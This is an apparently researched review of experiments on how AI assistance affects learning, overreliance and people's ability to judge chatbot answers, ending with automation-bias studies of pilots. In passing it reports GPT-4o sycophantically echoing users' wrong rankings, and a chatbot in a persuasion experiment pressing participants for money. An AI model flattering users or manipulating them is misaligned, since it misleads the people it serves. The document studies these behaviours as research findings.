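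People use many AI systems they did not choose. Bo and colleagues point out that companies now build AI into personal computers, customer service and search, which makes it nearly unavoidable. Someone may use an employer's assistant, a bank's chatbot and a search engine's summary in one day, and only one of them may show its sources. Companies that compete for users also have little reason to add delays and warnings that people dislike.

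The case for improving the design rather than relying on training is stronger when an institution chooses one system for a known set of tasks. A hospital can test how its doctors respond to citations and change the display if it misleads them. It should not expect training to make up for a bad display. Chanda and colleagues propose testing systems that flag weak search results or distinguish a passage that proves an answer from one that is only about the same subject.

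Showing sources was the most promising change in these experiments, because it improved discrimination and people liked it, but users still have to open the sources and judge what they prove. They could take that habit from one system to another, along with answering first and comparing an answer with its explanation. The experiments measured people while the links, delays and warnings were on the screen, so they don't show whether anyone would keep up these habits with a system that didn't prompt them.

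## Experiments that take the AI away and test what people can still do

Checking a source or an explanation helps only people who know enough to see what is wrong with it. They gain much of that knowledge by working through problems themselves, which a chatbot can make unnecessary. To find out whether AI use interferes with this learning, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI, then test everyone without it. AI help can raise scores during practice but lower scores on the later test, which measures what people can do alone.

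Warnings about AI and human ability often mix three claims: that people learn less while using AI, that they lose skills they already had, and that they become worse at judging AI answers. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) distinguish the first claim from the second in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*. They add that people may notice neither effect, because they still do well while the AI is helping.

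An exam straight after practice can show that people learned less, but not that they lost a skill or that their judgment got worse. To show that they lost a skill, researchers would have to measure it before and after a long period of AI use and compare them with people who didn't use AI. To show that their judgment got worse, researchers would have to give both groups a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and see which ones they accept.

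### Answers and hints in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked on practice problems and then took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4, or with only their notes and textbook.

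One chatbot, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT. It had the text of the problem and an instruction to help the student solve it. The other, GPT Tutor, also had the correct solution, the teachers' list of common student mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the full solution. For each chatbot, the table shows the average score of students who had neither chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

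| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam, a difference of about 5 points out of 100. The hints in GPT Tutor prevented this harm. Its users more than doubled the textbook group's practice score but did no better on the exam.

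GPT Tutor had the correct solutions as well as the instruction to give hints, so the exam scores alone can't show whether GPT Base harmed learning by making mistakes or by giving answers away. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, but they did not do significantly worse.

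Students seem to have copied the chatbot's answers without understanding them. Their most common request was just for the answer. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered their scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students should find arithmetic errors easier to catch.

The students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with GPT Base did not think they had done worse on the exam, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students who copied its answers would miss the same practice.

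### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers as part of a research programme at Anthropic. The participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that was new to them. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

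The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper prints 17%). They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The score gap was largest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors themselves.

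They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
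| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been better programmers to begin with. The averages imply that people without AI scored about 66%, so those who asked about concepts or requested explanations did about as well as people working alone. Only the two programmers in the last row did much better. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that effort without thought did not help.

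Participants received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to delegate. Someone who expected to use Trio at work for the next year would have more reason to ask how it worked.

### Giving up sooner

People who are used to instant answers may also stop trying when the help disappears. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. In two of them, people solved fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave participants three more problems, which they could skip without penalty. The third experiment used reading comprehension.

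| Task | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying from the AI. When the researchers used an unaided pretest instead, the gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. So the evidence that people did worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up sooner.

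In the experiment with the pretest, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who had ignored the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. These last two groups had both worked unaided, so the people who chose to ignore the AI were probably more able or more determined. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

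The people who lost the AI had not forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, although Liu and colleagues describe the results as impaired performance. The group without AI had practised more, because they had just solved about a dozen problems themselves and seen corrections to their mistakes. Some of those who lost the assistant may also have been annoyed, and they had no financial reason to keep trying because pay did not depend on the score.

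### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of reduced effort in the brain by recording electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people writing essays at the MIT Media Lab. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, the ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions involved in memory, attention and planning. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

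The word "debt" suggests that the harm lasts, but the evidence for that is limited. The finding that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote unaided comes from a last session with only 18 participants, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also question the analysis of the brain recordings and whether others could reproduce it, and they point out inconsistencies in how the paper reports its results.

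Even a flawless recording would be hard to interpret, because a person who writes less of an essay should show less of the brain activity that goes with writing. The poor recall is more relevant to learning, since a student who can't remember an essay has probably learned little from it. A memory test on a larger group could check the recall finding without recording brain activity.

### When people learned more with AI

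Other experiments with the same basic design have found that AI helps. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use ChatGPT or other AI tools, and about 70% of them did. On a test immediately afterwards, students without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access averaged 7.2 points more. A week later, students without access averaged 50.0%, and those with access were 3.9 points ahead.

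The gain after a week narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). Cheating may explain some of the earlier gain, because students allowed to use AI were more likely than the others to admit breaking the rules during the first test. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody reported breaking the rules during the test a week later.

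Contractor and Reyes also compared students by what they had asked the AI to do. Students who had it do the work submitted the highest-rated essays, but they had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. This group made up only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people. Six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed provide better evidence. In these, researchers randomly steered some learners towards using an AI as a tutor, which raised later test scores in four of the six experiments by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

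*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), from the company Handshake AI, is the largest recent trial of AI tutoring. 2,383 students took a practice version of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or videos on unrelated subjects, and took a second test alone. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 points more than the videos did, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring had about the same effect.

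Tutors that give hints have also done well elsewhere. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 people, those given mathematics hints written by ChatGPT had a learning gain of 17%, compared with about 2% for those without help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools that tested a model trained for teaching. Pupils supported by the model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Google built the model and helped run the trial, which was exploratory.

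These gains are compatible with the harm in Turkey because the comparison groups did different things. Northcutt and colleagues compared an hour of tutoring with an hour of irrelevant videos, whereas Bastani and colleagues compared GPT Base with practising alone. An AI lesson can be much better than no lesson and still be worse than practising alone. The tasks may matter too, because the Middlebury students had to understand a new subject, which a clear explanation helps with a lot, while the Turkish students had to solve the kind of problems in their exam that GPT Base had just solved for them.

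People may find it hard to ask only for hints, even when they know that asking for answers hurts their learning. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month trial with more than 200 students in chess clubs. All of them received automatic tips at important moments, but some could also ask for help at any time, including the best move. Those students improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students who had only the automatic tips. They asked for help more and more often, until they were requesting the best move every three or four moves, though they told interviewers they knew it would hurt their learning. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the automatic tips were better than none. Since these students already knew the dangers of asking for answers, a limit they agreed to in advance might have helped them more than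 a lesson on those dangers.

### Lost skills and weaker judgment

Most of this evidence comes from people who spent about an hour learning or practising something. It supports the claim that people can learn less while using AI, especially if they ask it for answers, but it can't show that experienced people lose skills they already had.

Macnamara and colleagues cite a test of pilots who had trained to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers flying with high levels of automation. The pilots' manual control was rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. Macnamara and colleagues predict that AI assistants will make skills decline faster than autopilots do, because they take over more of the thinking. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this prediction. Records of medical work, such as endoscopists'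 detection rates after AI use, come closer to a test.

None of these experiments measured whether practising with AI made people worse at judging its answers. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come closest, because people who can't find errors in code can't properly check code that an AI wrote. But those questions prompted people to look for an error, and a chatbot's confident answer includes no such prompt. The Turkish students, for example, probably knew enough arithmetic to catch the mistakes they copied.

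Researchers could test judgment directly by showing everyone the same right and wrong AI answers after practice. People who had practised with AI might even do better than those who had practised without it, if they had seen it fail and learned where it makes mistakes. Feedback during practice would make that more likely.

### What a calculator can and can't replace

Few adults do long division by hand, and most manage well without it. Bastani and colleagues accept the comparison with calculators up to a point, but they argue that ChatGPT takes over a much wider range of intellectual skills and is often wrong. Errors are a weaker objection now than when GPT-4 failed on half of the school's practice problems, but unlike a calculator, a chatbot is still more dependable on some questions than on others.

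Even with a calculator, people still need some math skills. Someone who uses one to multiply 38 by 52 doesn't need to know long multiplication, but they do need to know that the problem calls for multiplication. They also need to be able to estimate the answer. If they type 380 instead of 38, the screen will show 19,760, and they will notice the mistake only if they know the answer should be about 40 times 50, or 2,000. A more accurate calculator would not help, because it calculated correctly with the numbers they typed.

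People can therefore drop a skill fairly safely if the tool is reliable at that task and they can recognise a bad result some other way, or if a bad result would do little harm. Shen and Tamkin make a similar distinction in programming. Remembering the exact form of a command matters less now, because an AI or a quick search can correct it. Reading code, finding errors and understanding the underlying concepts still matter, because people need them to check what the AI wrote. Macnamara and colleagues allow that a skill may become unnecessary if AI becomes nearly perfect at it in nearly all circumstances, but they doubt this will happen soon in medicine, where doctors see new viruses and unusual injuries.

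Learners have more to lose from relying on AI than people who already have the skill. Liu and colleagues argue that students need to master fractions to learn algebra, even though a calculator can do the sums. An adult who learned arithmetic before buying a calculator already has a sense of roughly how large an answer should be, but a child who never works through sums may not develop one. The argument is reasonable because mathematics builds on itself, but their experiments tested adults for about 15 minutes and did not track anyone's later learning.

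The club treasurer can safely let a chatbot draft her letter to the tax office because she can read it before sending it. But she still has to know that the club's legal form affects its tax, or she won't think to tell the chatbot that the legal form has changed.

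## Trials of teaching students and the public to question AI answers

People who know enough to catch an error may still not look for one, like the Turkish students who copied their chatbot's arithmetic mistakes. Researchers have therefore tried teaching people to question AI answers, in lessons lasting from under a minute to three hours in total. Most of these trials measured how people use a chatbot. Very few gave people both right and wrong answers and recorded which ones they accepted, so there is little direct evidence on whether people's judgment improved.

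### A four-minute text for school leavers

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran a small trial with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to write prompts (the instructions a user types). The text included screenshots of real mistakes, and students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took them just under a minute.

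Everyone then worked on eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for seventh and eighth graders. Below each puzzle they saw GPT-4o's answer and reasoning. Four of the answers were wrong. In one puzzle, five people meet, four of them hug one, two, three and four times, and the student has to work out how often the fifth, Eerika, hugs. GPT-4o said she didn't hug anyone. That is impossible, because the person with four hugs must have hugged everyone else, but 17 of the 36 students accepted it.

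Students who read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. Puppart and Aru had excluded five students who skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds. Removing careless readers from only one group should, if anything, have made the lesson look more effective.

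Earlier texts had worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and under-reliance. Those experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin also told people when to be suspicious, which is more useful than a list of things that can go wrong.

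### Telling discrimination from distrust

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who get advice from an AI. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of the AI's right answers that a person accepts, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of its wrong answers that they accept.

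Suppose each answer strikes a person as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person accepts every answer above some cut-off. If a lesson makes them warier, they raise the cut-off, and both H and F fall. If it improves their discrimination, right and wrong answers move further apart in their mind. Psychologists call the distance between the two averages d′ (pronounced "d-prime") and calculate it like this:

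d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0.

For example, one person accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a d′ of about 1. A lesson that moved someone from the first pattern to the second would cut overreliance by two-thirds without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

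The group averages from Estonia give these results:

| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| z(H) | 0.874 | 0.336 |
| z(F) | 0.148 | −0.033 |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |

By this measure, students who read the full text were about half as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. With so few students, this only illustrates the method. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±0.6, so the text could have had no effect on this ability or even improved it slightly.

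Rejecting right answers would do more harm with a more accurate chatbot. If students behaved the same way with one that was right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, those who had read the full text would reject about 168 more right answers than the other students would, and only about four more wrong ones.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply made students distrust ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall by 7 points, and the trial was too small to rule out a much larger fall. The text did not make students think for longer, since both groups took about 1.6 minutes to decide on each answer. Students who spent longer on the wrong answers rejected more of them, and the same was true of the right answers. Telling students to slow down might therefore make them reject more answers, both right and wrong.

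### A two-hour workshop in a French school

Pupils sometimes recognise that a prompt is bad and use it anyway. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, observed 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 who had no special training. The pupils used ChatGPT to investigate six science problems, each with a suggested prompt that was either precise or vague. They judged each prompt, then used it or wrote their own. They used 84.9% of the prompts they had judged good and 75.9% of those they had judged bad. Trying a bad prompt can be sensible if one improves on it afterwards, but the pupils often asked no follow-up question.

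In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a two-hour workshop in which pupils practised acting on their doubts. It began by explaining how language models write text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may be wrong. The class discussed common faults in chatbot answers. Small groups then received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

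Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it worked on six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. They all attended the same school and were typically aged 13 to 15. Three of the suggested prompts were complete, and three lacked information that the chatbot needed. The workshop had used other subjects for practice, so those who attended had to apply what they had learned to new material.

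| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average d′ for choosing prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. Pupils from the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. They had a higher d′ for choosing prompts, a measure of how well they told good prompts from bad ones, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They may just have become less willing to use any suggested prompt.

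If so, the wariness did them little harm. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about 4 points lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it. Workshop pupils did not lose points this way, perhaps because they had learned what a good prompt should include.

The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop group may have been better at science to begin with. They also analysed the data as if they had assigned each pupil individually, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The pupils had a chatbot throughout, so their higher scores don't show that they learned more science. Nobody tested whether the new habits lasted beyond two days.

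The skills the workshop improved also differ from those needed to avoid overreliance. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague or generic answer, which a pupil can improve by asking for more, but a confident false answer may give no sign that anything is wrong. Clerc and colleagues explicitly left out checking facts against other sources, recognising sycophancy and deciding when not to use AI. Their results are good evidence that pupils can learn to question a chatbot more actively, but only indirect evidence that they would reject its wrong answers.

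### Teaching adults about flattery, persuasion and risky questions

People who question an AI more actively do not always make better decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training to counter chatbot sycophancy on 60 adults with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items in imagined survival emergencies, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final answer. They did this twice before the training and twice after. People with worse initial rankings received worse advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their mistakes.

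All participants watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. In a second video, 28 people learned five general tips for writing clear prompts, while 32 learned five ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The odds that GPT-4o would put a participant's wrong item in the same position as the participant had were about three-quarters lower with the sycophancy training than with the general tips. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include those items somewhere in its advice, and participants' final rankings were no more accurate.

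The comparison understates or misses any benefit of the first video, since both groups saw it. The smaller amount of copying may also be partly a return to normal, because on a related measure the chatbot had agreed more with the sycophancy group before the training. Still, the result suggests a limit to what users can achieve with better prompts, since asking for criticism may only rearrange the wrong items if neither the person nor the chatbot suggests the right one.

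Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to make people harder to persuade. They built LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which players play the role of a language model in training. Players predict the next token, imitate example answers and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can learn stereotypes and manipulative arguments. In a trial with 274 US adults, a comparison group watched a video about the history of AI instead.

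Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no particular reason, or promoted a specific hotel. Across the three situations, the odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the game. In the comparison group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that gave no particular reason. Reducing those odds by 42% would lower the figure to about 22%.

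The players resisted the charity as well as the scam, so the game may have made them warier in general. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the scam ($43.18 against $60.82). Players may therefore have partly distinguished the charity from the scam, but this comparison covers only people the chatbot persuaded. The participants also knew that no real money would leave their accounts, and the overall result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

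Two health lessons made people more cautious about asking ChatGPT higher-risk questions, but not lower-risk ones. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had not been to university. Participants rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For higher-risk questions, the average was 2.42 out of 5 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, compared with 3.12 without either.

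People became more cautious only where a mistake could do more harm, which is what a good lesson about deference should achieve. But the trial measured intentions, and someone worried about a symptom at night may act differently. It also concerned whether to ask ChatGPT at all, and people who do ask still have to judge the answer.

### Why questionnaires are a poor test of a lesson

Asking people how much they have learned seems to be a poor substitute for watching what they do, though it would be much easier. Before the science problems, Clerc and colleagues had all the pupils complete one questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits, and another about how they monitored their own thinking. The questionnaires' correlations with scores on the science problems were 0.01 and 0.04, practically zero. Neither questionnaire reliably predicted which prompts pupils used or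 whether they asked follow-up questions.

Abdelghani and colleagues had found that, in the earlier group of 63 pupils, those who reported better thinking habits were better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Clerc and colleagues found no reliable link of this kind in a group almost twice as large. The questionnaire about AI had been adapted but not formally validated for this age group, so a better one might be more informative.

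Trials with older people had similar results. The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they rejected more of its right answers. People who played LLMimic rated their AI literacy higher, but Fan and colleagues found that this rise did not explain why they were harder to persuade. A course could therefore get good feedback from participants without improving their judgment, or improve their behaviour in ways they don't notice.

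*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a 2023 experiment with a tutorial on logical reasoning. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate, but they did no better on questions where the AI misled them.

### Reading compared with practice

The Estonian students only read about ChatGPT's mistakes, while the French pupils practised responding to poor answers, which might explain why one lesson seemed to fail and the other seemed to work. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of reading and practice. The researchers randomly assigned students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four lessons on asking a chatbot for help with learning rather than for a finished solution.

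One group got the shortest lesson, a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. A second group read three comics in which a student writes a good prompt. A third group read the same stories and chose each part of the prompt from three options. The last group did this too, but also wrote each part themselves and revised it after automated feedback. Before and after the lesson, students wrote prompts to help an imaginary classmate. Assistants scored the prompts on six elements, such as describing the learner's level and telling the chatbot not to give away the answer. The average score before the lesson was about 24%.

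| Lesson | Typical time | Gain immediately afterwards | Gain about six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 0.9 min | 8 points | 6 points |
| Reading examples | 3.1 min | 39 points | 15 points |
| Choosing parts of a prompt | 11.1 min | 45 points | 17 points |
| Choosing, writing and revising | 36.9 min | 51 points | 24 points |

Practice worked better than reading, but reading produced about three-quarters of the gain in a twelfth of the time. Six weeks later, students who had practiced by writing and revising prompts had kept more of their gain than those who had read. The last test was harder in some ways. Students took the first two at home with chatbots available, but the last on paper during their final exam, with a single question on a topic the course had not covered. Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to these differences.

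The results come from the 431 students, out of 1,024 enrolled, who completed every stage. Every group received a lesson, so we can't tell how much students would have improved through ordinary experience. Average final exam marks ranged from 67% to 71% and did not differ significantly between groups. Xiao and colleagues measured whether students could write the kind of prompt they had just studied, which is much closer to the lesson than spotting a flaw in an unfamiliar argument. They did not test whether anyone rejected a wrong answer.

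Given these results, the difference between reading and practice probably does not fully explain what happened in Estonia and France. Reading can teach people a procedure they can follow straight away. It may be less useful for mathematics puzzles, where a student who remembers that ChatGPT makes mistakes still has to find the mistake. The French pupils could act on their doubts more easily because they could ask another question.

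The two trials may not conflict. The Estonian results are compatible with anything from a 27-point fall in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point rise, a range that includes the 15-point difference in the use of incomplete prompts in France. Neither trial established that a lesson had made students better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and both lessons may have made students somewhat warier. A larger trial would have to give some students a text and others a workshop, then test them all on the same right and wrong answers.

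Practice alone is not enough either. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) reports on a university algorithms course in which students evaluated AI-generated solutions to some homework problems instead of solving them. This did not measurably improve their exam results or their performance on a related problem. The paper suggests that the benefit may depend on how carefully teachers structure the evaluation. Longer training does not guarantee good judgment, since wrong advice has misled even doctors trained in AI.

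### What feedback adds to practice

People who practise judging answers need to find out whether they were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers then compared how often it persuaded each group in the fifth.

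When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently helpful chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful chatbot 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time. Four conversations with a chatbot that was always wrong had not taught them that it was unreliable. An earlier group got only 47% of the questions right when choosing between two options, so participants could seldom detect the chatbot's errors themselves.

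Feedback taught people how far to trust a particular chatbot, which is different from teaching them which of its answers to trust. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, and this advantage appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Students who practise on a chatbot that is always wrong could learn to distrust it and still be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. To teach that skill, a lesson has to mix right and wrong answers and show students what distinguishes them.

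A completed trial in China tested something close to this. In *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), 480 students in 24 vocational college classes attended four weekly 45-minute sessions on career decisions. Half the classes used AI and half did not. Half the classes in each group also received prompts for making a decision, which covered its aim, the evidence, the alternatives, the trade-offs and when to think again. The teachers gradually withdrew these prompts so that students would learn to work without them.

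Afterwards, students who had trained with AI judged ten pieces of advice without the prompts. Some of the advice was sound, and the rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or rested on too little information. Students got credit for an item only if they responded suitably to the advice, reached a suitable final judgment and explained their reasons. This test covers much more of judgment than counting how often people accept an answer. For example, it checks whether students notice that advice serves the wrong goal.

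Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended, although according to the registry entry he fixed the scoring key before recruiting students. Of the 120 students assigned to AI with the decision prompts, 114 completed a test on revising their judgments after advice, compared with 103 of the 120 assigned to AI alone. The entry contains no results. If the decision prompts helped students reject bad advice without rejecting more good advice, that would be stronger evidence than the Estonian or French trial could provide that students can be taught to tell the two apart.

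## Trials with doctors and pilots

Pilots and doctors ought to be better than students at rejecting bad advice from a machine, because they know their field, train with their equipment, and are responsible for what goes wrong. Psychologists studied how much these advantages protect pilots long before chatbots existed, and researchers have recently run similar trials with doctors who use language models.

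### Missed warnings and wrong instructions

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, divided errors caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. A radiologist makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by reporting a tumour because the software marked healthy tissue.

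*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to stay on a moving target. They also watched a map and several gauges, and had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. For 40 of them, a computerised aid announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave correct instructions for 88, gave wrong instructions for six and missed six. The table shows the average number of events students handled correctly, with a few figures worked out by subtraction.

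| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no warning | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped overall because it was usually right. But a student who followed it without ever looking at the instruments would have handled 88 events correctly, so students who had both the aid and the instruments did hardly any better than the aid alone would have.

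Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, although they could have caught the errors by glancing at a gauge. Excessive trust does not explain this, because on average they underestimated the aid, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. The joystick took up most of their attention, which may be why their doubts made so little difference. Teaching people only to trust a machine less might therefore not make them check it.

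### Warnings, crews and responsibility

In another study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick trained some participants to recognise automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, but not omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't warn them. Omission errors are harder to catch because there is no instruction to check, so people have to keep watching the instruments themselves. A chatbot user has the same difficulty when an accurate reply about a drug leaves out an important side effect.

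A second person did not help. Two-person crews missed unannounced problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Simply reminding people to check was also less effective than explaining the bias to them, according to a summary of the study in Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*

Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested whether accountability keeps professional pilots from relying too much on automation, using simulated flights in cockpits with computer screens in place of most dials. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, so professionals' later accounts of whether they checked are unreliable.

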